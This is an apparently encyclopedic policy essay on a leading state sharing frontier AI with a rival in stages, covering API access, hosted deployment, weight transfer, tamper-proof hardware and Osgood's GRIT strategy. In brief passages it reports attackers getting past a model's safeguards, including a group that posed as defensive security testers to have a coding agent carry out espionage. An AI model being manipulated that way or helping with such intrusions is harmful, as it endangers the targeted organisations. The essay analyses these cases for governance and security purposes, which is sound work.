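# Sharing AI with a rival state in stages, from API access to hosted deployment to weight transfer

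## The proposal to share AI with a rival in stages

Staged sharing is a proposal for how a state that leads in artificial intelligence (AI) might deal with a rival state. The leader would give the rival access to its best AI systems a little at a time, waiting after each concession to see how the rival responded. It would make a larger concession if the rival cooperated and end the process if the rival was hostile, ideally before giving away anything it could not take back. In most writing on the subject, the United States is the leader and China is the rival, though the reasoning would apply to any two states in the same position.

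What the leader would share is access to frontier models, the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. The access comes in three stages:

- With API access (API stands for application programming interface), the rival uses a model that stays on the provider's computers, by sending requests and receiving answers.
- With hosted deployment, a copy of the model runs in a guarded data centre on machines set aside for the rival, which cannot extract the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up.
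- With weight transfer, the rival receives the weights and can run, copy and modify the model without the provider.

A stage may take several steps, each made up of one concession and the response to it. The leader might first let a few of the rival's hospitals and universities use a model through an API, then extend access to industry once the rival has done something in return.

### Models, weights and computing power

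*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes three technical inputs to an AI model: data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". A developer trains a frontier model by running vast amounts of data through it on thousands of specialised chips, gradually adjusting the model's weights. Training takes far more computation than any other part of development. The trained model's abilities are in its weights, and anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run many copies of the model or train it further for their own purposes.

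Trading model weights is very different from trading chips, which are physical objects that a state can refuse to ship. A model is software, and Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that anyone who has it can copy it without limit and at no cost. A state that sends its weights to a rival keeps its own copy and can use it as before, but it permanently loses the power to decide who else has one.

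Weights are also of little use without chips. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its model Kimi K3 for anyone to download. Its deployment guidance recommends linked systems of 64 or more AI chips, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on how states can cope with losing access to foreign models. The United States had roughly three-quarters of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China about 15%, according to 2025 figures from the research group Epoch AI cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). A rival with API access therefore uses some of the provider's chips as well as its model, while a rival that receives only weights has to obtain its own chips.

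### Why a leader would offer access

The United States and China are both moving towards tighter control of their AI models. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* describes American authorities using export controls to decide which models the public may use and which are open only to approved users, partly because they suspect Chinese entities could use advanced American models to attack critical infrastructure. China has a similar fear and is moving to require that its most capable models stay closed. Some American analysts would limit even safety cooperation to nontechnical subjects. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) favours subjects such as frameworks for managing risk, because a technical lead of even a few months could matter. The leading state would therefore need a good reason to share, and the literature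 offers three.

One idea behind the proposal is that states can be persuaded to accept limits in exchange for access. The usual precedent is the United States' offer of help with civilian nuclear technology to states that joined a regime against the spread of nuclear weapons. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, cites it in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He proposes that the United States offer China a deal, but only once it is clear that the United States will win the race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). China would get a promise of noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits, and would accept nonproliferation and safety norms. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had earlier suggested that access to frontier AI could draw states into a governance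 regime, but called this possibility speculative.

The most detailed version of the bargain is in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. The note sketches a US-led coalition of democracies that would jointly build AGI. Countries outside the coalition would get cheap but restricted API access, the right to trade in AI products, a share of the equity and a commitment that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty, but only if they agreed to stop training frontier models.

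A second reason to share is to weaken the rival's motive to race or steal. Forethought wants outsiders to gain from its project partly so that they have less reason to take its weights, cut corners on safety or resort to brinkmanship. Goldstein and Salib argue that a state that sees itself falling permanently behind in a decisive military technology has a strong incentive to attack before the gap becomes hopeless. Since copying a model costs nothing, they add, the leader could close the gap at any time by sharing its own. But they warn that a state might promise to share its best model, secretly develop a better one and hand over the inferior version. They therefore propose that the two states build the best model together in a joint laboratory and split the computing power for running it roughly equally.

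The remaining reason for sharing is that it might make a later, larger settlement easier to believe in. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) start from the possibility that other governments come to believe powerful AI would let the United States threaten their survival. That belief could tempt them into preventive war, whether or not it is correct. A promise of good behaviour may not reassure them, because an aggressive state could make the same promise and break it once it was dominant. Even a sincere promise may not outlast the government that made it. Patell and Guest therefore look to costly signals, which are evidence of trustworthiness because a trustworthy state is more willing to send them than an untrustworthy one. Sharing a valuable model while the balance of power is still fairly even might be such a signal.

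This last reason also shows that each side is unsure how the other would behave. The leader wants to know whether the rival would use the models against it, and the rival wants to know whether the leader would use its lead to dominate, or would cut off access once the rival depended on it.

### Where the parts of the idea come from

The idea of widening access in stages is borrowed from AI developers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that a developer planning to publish a model's weights can first widen access gradually, watching for unexpected uses and adjusting its safeguards. The developer learns about the model and its users in general, while a leading state that shares AI in stages mainly learns about its rival.

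The rule for moving from one stage to the next predates modern AI. During the Cold War, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed GRIT (graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction), a strategy in which one side announces unilateral concessions and makes larger ones as the other side responds. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) applies a related idea to AI companies. It argues that trust between developers is self-reinforcing, because when one company demonstrably trusts another more, the other has reason to trust it more in return. A visible loss of trust spreads in the same way.

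Whether this can work between states depends on their incentives. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous for everyone that it is better described as a trust dilemma than as a prisoners' dilemma. A trust dilemma has two stable outcomes, mutual cooperation and a race. Both states prefer mutual cooperation, but each will cooperate only if it is confident enough that the other will too, so a process that builds confidence could shift the outcome. Reassurance would not help in a prisoners' dilemma, because each state would do better by racing whatever the other did.

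Sastry and colleagues come closest to combining reciprocity with access. They discuss a "CERN for AI", an international project modeled on the European particle physics laboratory, in which many states would pay for one large computing cluster. They note that rival states already work together on projects of this kind, such as the International Space Station. Members could build trust by raising their investments "tit for tat", each putting in more as the others did and withholding money if it had safety or security concerns. The investments would also be informative, because the more a state had put into the common project, the less likely it would be to have a secret one of similar size.

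The same passage lists ways of giving members the finished model. They could use it through an API. If information security were good enough, the project could send the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country. If the risks looked low, perhaps because better models had overtaken this one, the project could publish the weights for everyone. Sastry and colleagues present these options as alternatives, although they resemble successive stages. In their account, funding rises tit for tat, but they do not make a state's access depend on how it has responded to earlier access.

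Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, develops the scheme for a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. Belfield, a co-author of the earlier paper, again presents two options, API access and the transfer of weights to licensed entities, and compares the second to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to inspected power stations. Inspectors would check that the licensed entities did not copy the model or retrain it in ways that gave it dangerous abilities. Trust and investment would grow together with each generation of chips and models. The partnership is for allies, and Belfield thinks adversaries are unlikely to be invited because the risk of espionage and theft would be unacceptably high. Belfield would instead offer adversaries evidence about the project in the form of redacted risk assessments,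 test results and perhaps inspections.

The wider literature on benefit sharing offers reasons to share AI and a way to classify what is shared. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic and wider social benefits. It sorts the options into three groups: resources for developing AI, such as compute, data and expertise; access to finished systems, through applications, APIs or open models; and financial proceeds, such as a share of company profits. API access, hosted deployment and weight transfer belong mostly to the second group, although a rival that holds a model's weights can also use them to develop its own models.

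Much of that literature is about sharing AI with poorer countries to support growth and technological independence, but it also discusses strategic motives. In a summary of *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis mention making access conditional on common safety standards, sharing defensive tools (for instance against cyberattacks or pandemics), and reducing what a state thinks it would lose by coming second. A leading state could make such offers to a rival as well as to an ally. For example, it could offer monitored use of a strong model, or a narrow model that is useful mainly for defence, in return for a commitment to halt some dangerous line of development. Monitored use would probably change the balance of power between the two states only a little, while transferring the weights of a frontier model could change it a great deal.

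No author appears to have proposed offering a rival API access, then hosted deployment, then weight transfer as a single sequence. The proposal combines the parts described above. Forethought's note includes two of the stages, restricted API access for outsiders and, separately, the release of weights by a two-thirds vote, but it does not present the first as a step toward the second. Current policy writing often favors gradual approaches. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* would postpone red lines and limits on releasing models until gradual confidence-building had restored some minimum of trust. That process, however, consists of talks on narrowly defined risks and does not include sharing models.

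If the leader stopped at API access, it would keep control, but the rival would risk being cut off. A provider can switch off an API in a day, and Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states can use shared benefits to coerce others. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* explains Chinese support for open weights in part by this worry, since holding the weights lets government, financial and military users run a model offline on classified data without depending on a foreign provider. A rival with this worry may accept API access as a first step, but it is unlikely to give up much of its own programme in return.

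### The argument in four premises

Put together, the case for staged sharing rests on four premises.

1. *The stages rise in risk, and the leader can undo the early ones.* API access exposes the leader to less harm than hosted deployment, and hosted deployment to less than weight transfer. If the rival behaves badly during either of the earlier stages, the leader can withdraw access and be roughly where it was before.
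2. *Reciprocated steps reveal intentions.* A rival that means to keep a settlement will answer concessions differently from one that means to exploit them, so the leader learns something from each answer.
3. *The rival can give something observable in return.* There are concessions that matter to the leader, that the rival is able to make, and that the leader can see the rival making. The most demanding way of seeing is verification, which means checking by inspection or technical means that a commitment is kept, without relying on goodwill.
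4. *The sequence can finish before events overtake it.* The two states can get through enough steps before the rival catches up by itself, new models make the shared ones irrelevant, or one side gains so large an advantage that it no longer needs the other's trust.

The conclusion is that a leader can start with a small risk and increase it only as evidence of the rival's good faith grows, until it is reasonable to transfer weights or make a similarly large commitment.

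Reversibility limits what the leader loses if it has misjudged the rival, and the exchange of steps is supposed to make a misjudgement less likely. For that, the rival has to contribute something visible, or the leader can judge it only by what it says. The time available limits the number of exchanges. Dividing the process into smaller steps reduces the leader's risk on each one but requires more steps to finish.

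## What API access, hosted deployment and weight transfer each hand over

The case for staged sharing assumes that each stage exposes the leader to more harm than the one before, and that the leader can undo the first two. Whether this is true depends on where the weights are, who sees what the rival does with the model, and who can stop the model or change its safeguards (the measures that keep it from helping with dangerous requests).

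Hosted deployment hands over different things depending on where the rival's copy runs. It could run in the provider's own cloud, in a guarded data centre on the rival's soil, or on sealed hardware, meaning chips that the rival owns but cannot open. Sealed hardware would hide the weights from the rival and the rival's requests from the leader, but a version that two hostile states could both rely on is still only a proposal.

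| Form of access | Who holds the weights | Who sees the requests | Who can switch the model off | Who can change the safeguards | Whose chips | What can leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API access | Provider | Provider | Provider, or its government | Provider | Provider's | Answers, and whatever the rival makes with them |
| Hosted: provider's cloud | Provider | Provider, unless the hardware hides them | Provider, or its government | Provider | Provider's, set aside for the rival | Same as API access |
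| Hosted: guarded data centre on the rival's soil | Provider, within the rival's physical reach | Depends on the agreement | Provider, while it controls the machines | Provider, while it controls the machines | Either side's | Answers, plus the weights if the rival seizes or breaks into the machines |
| Hosted: sealed hardware (proposed) | Rival, in a form it cannot read | Rival | Provider if the chips need a renewable licence, otherwise only the rival | Whoever signs the updates, or nobody | Rival's | Answers, plus the weights if the rival breaks into a device |
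| Weight transfer | Rival | Rival | Rival | Rival | Rival's | Everything, including to third parties |

### API access and the order of June 2026

With API access, the weights stay on the provider's servers, as the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), so the provider can log every request, cap usage and refuse particular tasks. The American developer Anthropic, for example, required customers of its model Claude Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get round the model's safeguards, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

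The leading state could begin with something narrower than an ordinary API, and so decide who benefits, for what purpose and how much. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests that the United States let a negotiated list of important Chinese firms use Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding security flaws, in exchange for Chinese restraint. Anthropic's engineers would test the firms' own code for them, and the amount of text the model processed would be limited.

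API access still hands over whatever the model produces. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent for espionage against roughly thirty organisations. According to *Sovereign by necessity*, the group had persuaded the model that it was doing defensive security testing and had it carry out an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. A few of the intrusions had succeeded by the time Anthropic detected them, though it would have had little chance of noticing them at all if the model had been running on the group's own machines. A recipient can also use a model's answers to help train a competing model.

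The best test so far of whether a leader can withdraw API access came in June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 pm on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before Anthropic gave any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

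The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model had also written code to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic thought the order was an overreaction and later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could do the same.

The order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. *Sovereign by necessity* reports that companies using the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same moment, because the legal duty fell on the model's supplier. On June 26 the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but left Fable 5 under control. It lifted the controls on both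 models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1, nineteen days after the order, under what Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes as a fragile truce between the company and the administration. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Because the model runs on machines Anthropic controls, the company could change the safeguards for all users at once.

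The episode supports the premise about speed, since a government ended use of a frontier model worldwide within hours without touching any machines abroad. But the cutoff was poorly targeted. A leader that wanted to cut off one rival while still serving everyone else would need to know which users belonged to the rival. That would be easier under a negotiated arrangement with known accounts, though the 2025 espionage group used ordinary commercial accounts. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer.

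The order's legal basis was also uncertain. The Commerce Department had told companies in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown calls the department's new position novel, and one customer with employees in Canada went to court to overturn the order. Anthropic complied but objected publicly. A rival that accepted API access would therefore depend on a company and a government that may disagree, and perhaps on the courts.

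Switching the models off also harmed the United States. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that the order damaged trust in American AI in ways that the reversal did not repair. The day after the order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released the weights of its model GLM-5.2 and advertised access without borders. Z.ai must have trained the model before the order, so the order explains the advertising better than it explains the release. But the advertising addressed a real worry, and a leader that withdraws access from a rival should expect other customers to take note.

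Withdrawal also doesn't undo what the rival has already gained. A rival that has used a model to find flaws in another country's power grid still knows about them afterwards. The leader can end further use of the model, but that may not return it to roughly where it was before, as the premise assumes. How far it falls short depends on what the rival was able to do in the meantime.

### Hosting in the provider's cloud or on the rival's soil

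Running a copy of the model in the provider's own cloud gives the rival little more control than API access does. The rival gets reserved machines, so other customers cannot crowd it out, but the provider still holds the weights and can turn the machines off. The rival could gain privacy through confidential computing, a set of hardware features that use encryption to keep data unreadable outside a protected area of the machine and let the machine prove which program it is running. Customers can then check that only approved code handles their data and that even the cloud company's administrators cannot read it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports that leading AI companies also regard the technology as essential for protecting their most capable models.

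Hiding the requests from the model's owner as well as from the cloud company is harder, because the owner normally runs the model. *Tyche* (2025) describes a working prototype that decrypts a Llama model inside a protected area of memory. This area has no access to files or the network and can exchange data only with the user's own protected machine, which keeps the weights hidden from the user and the prompts hidden from the owner. The protection slowed the program by about 2%, but the model was small, and the prototype does not yet support secure use of GPUs, the chips on which large models run.

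A data centre on the rival's soil would offer the rival more, but it would also put the weights within its reach. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes how to protect weights against the most capable state attackers. The weights stay in "weight enclaves", networks connected to the outside only through controlled boundaries. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only authorised software. Users can still send requests through an API, but a cap on outgoing data makes it slow to smuggle out something as large as a frontier model. Kimi K3, for instance, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, and with a cap of one megabyte a second, copying them out would take about a month even if nothing else used the connection.

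Such a cap helps against hackers and dishonest employees, but not much against a host that can walk in and take the machines. *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential computing in the cloud, assumes that whoever houses the hardware will not attack it physically, for example by probing the memory connections or swapping memory modules. It needs this assumption because researchers have repeatedly shown that such attacks work on current designs. When the machines are on the rival's soil, the rival is the host. The leader could post its own guards inside, but the rival would control the roads, electricity and police outside.

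Switching the model off would be harder too. A leader with no staff on site could signal the machines to stop, but the rival could block the signal. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that the only reliable remote off-switch is a licence that expires. The chips stop working unless they receive a fresh licence, and the leader ends access by not issuing one. This protects the weights only if the rival cannot get at them on the stopped machines, so the chips would also have to erase their memory if tampered with.

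The United States nearly regulated this kind of hosting. The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 would have required data centres running controlled frontier models in a middle tier of countries to allow access to the weights only through a narrow interface, so that even employees with physical access could not steal them. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, America's main rival, faced a near-total ban. The Trump administration rescinded the framework in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect.

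### Sealed hardware and sharing that the leader cannot withdraw

Petrie and colleagues propose a more ambitious solution, which they call flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure together with a second chip, the guarantee processor, through which all data and instructions would have to pass. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets, including the private key it uses to prove its identity. It could also destroy the AI chip.

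One use of such devices is "controlled deployment", which would let a leader share a model as follows:

1. The rival's devices prove that they are genuine and that they enforce the agreed rules.
2. The leader encrypts the weights so that only those particular devices can decrypt them.
3. The devices run the model with its safeguards in place and return answers to the rival. The weights never leave the enclosures in readable form.
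4. The leader does not see the requests or the answers.

A leader that wanted to be able to end the rival's access could add an expiring licence. Without one, the rival would have what Petrie and colleagues call "irrevocable private black box access". The rival could use the model for as long as it liked, but could not modify it, copy it to other machines or remove its safeguards.

A leading state might deliberately give up its ability to cut off a rival's access, because a rival that can lose access at any moment has good reason to keep racing. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss controlled deployment as a way to preserve the balance of power between major states. States could agree to share their leading models, perhaps at a market price. In principle, the hardware could enforce the agreement by blocking the use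 of a new model until its developer had shared it, but that would probably require a trusted third party to act as an escrow agent. Aarne and Petrie think it more likely that states would enforce sharing by other means and use the hardware to ensure that sharing did not expose the weights.

It is hard to make access impossible to withdraw while still allowing updates. FlexHEG devices might have to install new firmware every three months or so to keep working, so whoever signs the firmware could end access by declining to sign. One remedy is to require signatures from several states. Another is a permanent baseline of permitted uses, which could include running one particular model with one set of safeguards. But mistakes in a permanent baseline would be hard to repair, and Petrie and colleagues warn that the full danger of a model may become clear only long after its release. When Amazon's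 researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic had a fix within three weeks. Had the model been running under a permanent baseline in another country, the weakness might have stayed for good. With shared signatures, the leader would have needed the rival's consent to fix it.

Both states would also have to trust the devices. The rival would worry about hidden backdoors, and Aarne and Petrie cite long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that each side could supply its own guarantee processor, with the device locking itself if the two disagreed. Each side could also make one of two nested enclosures. The leader would worry about tampering. Inspectors might take apart one finished device in every thousand. If an attacker had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the inspectors would have about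 a 63% chance of finding at least one. With only one compromised device, the chance would be 0.1%, and Aarne and Petrie note that one may be enough to extract a model. Other checks would include observers in the factories and random allocation of devices to buyers. Inspection at the factory, however, cannot detect what the rival does to a device after delivery, when the safety of the weights depends on the enclosure.

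The hardware also cannot detect whether a user wants to repair a flaw in a computer system or exploit it, because finding the flaw takes the same computation either way. With API access, a provider can at least look for suspicious patterns across many requests, but a leader that has promised the rival privacy has to rely on the safeguards it built in beforehand.

Developers already use confidential computing, but in April 2025, when Petrie and colleagues were writing, the versions for GPUs did not yet cover work spread over several chips, and a frontier model may need dozens. They expected that very high physical security and sophisticated verification could take several years to develop, and that early versions might have to rely on locks, tamper-evident seals and cameras. The companion paper *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares approaches ranging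 from software changes to custom hardware and describes a trade-off between security and speed of deployment.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues more optimistically that current hardware can already protect weights on machines that belong to someone else. It cites a system that keeps a company's model inside a protected enclave on the user's own device. That may be enough against ordinary customers, but a state could give the machine to a well-equipped laboratory for months, and the physical attacks mentioned in *C8s* suggest that current enclaves would not keep the weights secure.

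### Weight transfer and the need for chips

Weight transfer ends the leader's technical control. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from two Chinese organisations, Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, describes what a developer gives up. Once the weights are out, the developer can no longer monitor use or trace abuse to its source. Users can remove safeguards by training the model further, and may weaken them by accident even when they train it on harmless data. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. The framework notes that a company can release a closed model's weights later but cannot undo the release.

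The framework covers models that anyone can download. Sending weights to a single government differs in one respect, because that government may have its own reasons to guard them. The leader could ask it to guard the weights and keep the safeguards in place, but would need inspectors or spies to check that it did.

The rival would still need its own chips to run the model. *Sovereign by necessity* estimates that a modest national computing system, enough for government work and critical infrastructure, would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. The weights may be useless to a small country that cannot afford this. China already has large data centres, so its number of chips would determine how many copies it could run and how quickly it could retrain them. A leader with several times as much computing power would keep an advantage even after the transfer, as long as the rival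 could not obtain more chips.

API access lets the leader limit how much computing power the rival uses, as in the proposal to cap Chinese firms' use of Mythos, but each of the rival's requests takes up capacity the leader could have used itself.

### Who has to trust whom

A rival that relies on API access has to trust the leader. *Sovereign by necessity* borrows two terms for the risks from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. A state at the hub of a network can cut others off, which is the chokepoint effect, or watch what passes through, which is the panopticon effect. A ministry that used the leader's model for planning would be exposed to both, because the leader could read its questions and could cut off its access in a crisis. The leader could also attach conditions to continued access. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China as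 part of its AI partnership with the United States.

States have already had to choose between relying on a foreign service and building their own in satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China each built their own system, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. If even European allies would not rely on American assurances about GPS, a rival would probably use API access while continuing to build its own AI.

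Weight transfer requires the leader to trust the rival, because the rival can use the model in private for as long as it likes and the leader has only a promise about how. Moving from API access to weight transfer therefore shifts the burden of trust from the rival to the leader. The shift is gradual only if hosted deployment works as a middle stage. Hosting in the provider's cloud leaves nearly all of the burden on the rival. A data centre on the rival's soil divides it, because the leader can still cut off access but the rival may now be able to steal the model. Sealed hardware would reduce the burden on both sides somewhat, because each would be trusting a device it had helped to design and inspect.

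Under API access, the leader sees the rival's requests, which are evidence of what the rival wants the model for. If the rival gains privacy at a later stage, the leader loses this evidence just as its own exposure increases.

### One scale of risk or several

If the model and its safeguards stay the same, the risk that the rival ends up with usable weights rises at each stage. It is low while the model stays on the provider's machines, higher once those machines are within the rival's reach, and certain with weight transfer. Other risks follow a different order. A copy on sealed hardware with no licence is harder to withdraw than one in a guarded data centre, though it may keep the weights safer. The leader can no longer see the rival's requests once it grants privacy, which it could do while the model is still in its own cloud.

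Differences between models can matter more than differences between stages. *Sovereign by necessity* recounts a July 2026 test in which British and American government institutes checked whether AI models could exploit 41 recent flaws in a widely used piece of software. Kimi K3, whose weights were about to become public, never achieved the most serious result, which was running code of its choice. The most capable closed models, tested with their safeguards off, did so on about 20 of the flaws on average. A rival with API access to one of those models without safeguards could probably do more damage in cyberspace than one holding Kimi K3's weights. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model with different safeguards, yet Anthropic offered one to the public and the other to a few trusted partners.

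The leader would therefore have to choose a model, safeguards, users and an amount of computing power as well as a stage. Transferring an old model's weights might be a smaller concession than giving API access to a new one. The premise is strongest for API access and for hosting in the provider's cloud, where the leader can stop further use within hours. It is weakest for a data centre on the rival's soil, because a rival that extracted the weights there would already have what a weight transfer would give it.

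## Osgood's strategy of graduated reciprocation

Staged sharing takes its rule for deciding when to offer more from GRIT, a Cold War strategy that Charles Osgood set out in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. Osgood was writing about the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, and some of his rules fit AI sharing badly.

Osgood started from how arms races work. One side takes a step without asking the other, the step provokes a response, and the responses grow. *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind* (Osgood, 1983) argues that a state could use the same process to reduce tension. It would take small conciliatory steps, well within the limits of its own security, that invited similar steps in return.

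Osgood thought deeds were necessary because each side had come to see the other as a villain, and words alone would not change that. People who believe their own country is good tend to conclude that its opponent must be bad, so they excuse their own side for sending troops to an enemy's border and condemn the enemy for doing the same. According to *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), a news report of his talk to a disarmament group, Osgood defined a unilateral initiative as a peaceful act that "offers a template for equivalent activities on the other side". For example, the United States might withdraw from some foreign bases, or make its early-warning system work in both directions to show that it did not intend to strike first.

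### The six ground rules

The full name of the strategy in the 1962 book is "a graduated and reciprocated, unilaterally initiated, tension-decreasing system". Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes six of its ground rules:

1. *Graduated risk.* The initiator takes larger risks only as the opponent reciprocates.
2. *Diversity.* The initiatives vary in place and in kind. They can be cultural, scientific, economic, political or legal as well as military.
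3. *Unpredictability.* Until the initiator announces a step, the opponent cannot tell what kind of step it will be, or where and when it will happen.
4. *Sincerity.* The initiator really intends to reduce tension. Allies and enemies would soon notice if it did not.
5. *Public announcement.* The initiator announces each step before taking it, presents it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invites the opponent to respond in some form.
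6. *Persistence.* The initiatives continue for a considerable time, even if the opponent does not respond at once or tension rises elsewhere.

The rules were partly a response to earlier failures. *An Analysis of the Cold War Mentality* (1961) notes that both superpowers had already made tentative gestures, with little result. Neither had made its gestures part of a consistent policy, announced them in advance or said what response it hoped for, and both had used them as ammunition in the Cold War. A sustained series of steps was supposed to work better because public opinion at home and abroad would eventually press the other side to respond.

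The rule on persistence is the hardest for a government to accept. Osgood compared it to the steady pounding of a nail and admitted that it "raises the hackles of most military men".

### The ten rules and the safety of the initiator

Osgood later expanded the list. The nonproliferation researcher Sarah Bidgood notes that the ten criteria he published in 1980 put much more emphasis on protecting the initiator if the other side defects. Under the first two of the ten rules in his 1983 essay, an initiative must not reduce the initiator's capacity to inflict unacceptable nuclear retaliation or cripple its capacity to answer conventional aggression in kind. Osgood called nuclear forces a security base from which a state could take limited risks. He wanted them to be openly retaliatory and no larger than deterrence required. He wanted conventional forces to stay roughly equal wherever the two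 sides confronted each other, though both sides could reduce them while keeping that balance.

Under the 1983 rules, the initiator continues even if the opponent does not respond, but with steps of about the same risk as before. Osgood thought this kept the risk within reasonable limits. The total risk can still grow, however, because ten unanswered concessions may do the initiator far more harm than one. Varying the initiatives helps by spreading the losses across different areas.

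Other additions concern credibility. The initiator carries out each announced step on schedule, whether or not the opponent has promised anything. Each step should be as unambiguous and easy to verify as possible. The initiator should not mix threats with conciliation, because each destroys the credibility of the other. It should invite a response without specifying exactly what it must be, since an exact specification sounds like a demand and implies a threat. Osgood believed that an opponent changes its attitude most when it chooses for itself how to reciprocate. The rule on unpredictability does not appear among the ten.

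In the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), the nuclear policy scholar Matthew Bunn writes that Osgood wanted steps that were small and reversible enough not to endanger the initiator, but large enough to convince the adversary that something had really changed.

### Tit-for-tat, negotiation and appeasement

GRIT differs from tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates on the first move and then copies the other side's last move. Tit-for-tat works well between players who are already cooperating, but if both use it and fall into mutual hostility, neither has a reason to stop. GRIT is meant for that situation. The initiator makes a concession after a hostile act or no act at all, explains why, and keeps making concessions for a while without a response. Sastry and colleagues' plan for an international AI project, in which members raise their investments tit for tat,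 has no such way to start cooperation between enemies.

Under GRIT, one side acts first and leaves the other to decide how to respond, whereas in negotiated arms control the two sides agree on terms before either has to act. Osgood wrote that the strategy "is more like courtship than marriage, more like a conversation than a prayer", with each side watching the other, sometimes leading and sometimes following. The steps may lead to negotiations or revive stalled ones.

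GRIT differs from appeasement, in which a state gives an aggressor what it demands, hoping the aggressor will demand no more. Under GRIT, the initiator chooses the concessions, keeps its deterrent and makes larger offers only after the other side responds. Osgood also warned against opening with a large concession, because the opponent might see it as weakness and become more aggressive. Horowitz's 1965 essay *Unilateral Initiatives* similarly distinguishes such initiatives from unilateral disarmament, in which one state rapidly dismantles its whole military establishment, or at least its nuclear arsenal, and expects the other to follow.

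### The laboratory tests

Apart from the American-Soviet thaw of 1963, most of the tests of GRIT that Osgood could cite were psychology laboratory experiments. In these, two players usually played a Prisoner's Dilemma over many rounds, choosing each time whether to cooperate or defect.

Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, had 32 groups and 32 individuals play 30 rounds against an apparently human opponent that followed one of four programmed strategies:

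- In the GRIT strategy, the opponent stated its general intention, announced its choices and retaliated to some extent when exploited.
- In the competitive strategy, it used announcements to deceive.
- In the tit-for-tat strategy, it sent no messages.
- In the control strategy, it cooperated half the time.

GRIT drew more cooperation than any of the other three strategies, from both groups and individuals. The result for groups is encouraging because governments make decisions in groups, and earlier research had found groups less conciliatory than individuals. In the last ten rounds, all four opponents cooperated every time and made no announcements, and the differences in how much cooperation they drew disappeared towards the end. Consistent cooperation eventually drew as much cooperation as GRIT had, even from players whose opponent had earlier deceived them. The experiment doesn't show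 how much of GRIT's advantage over tit-for-tat came from the strategy itself, since only the GRIT player could explain what it was doing.

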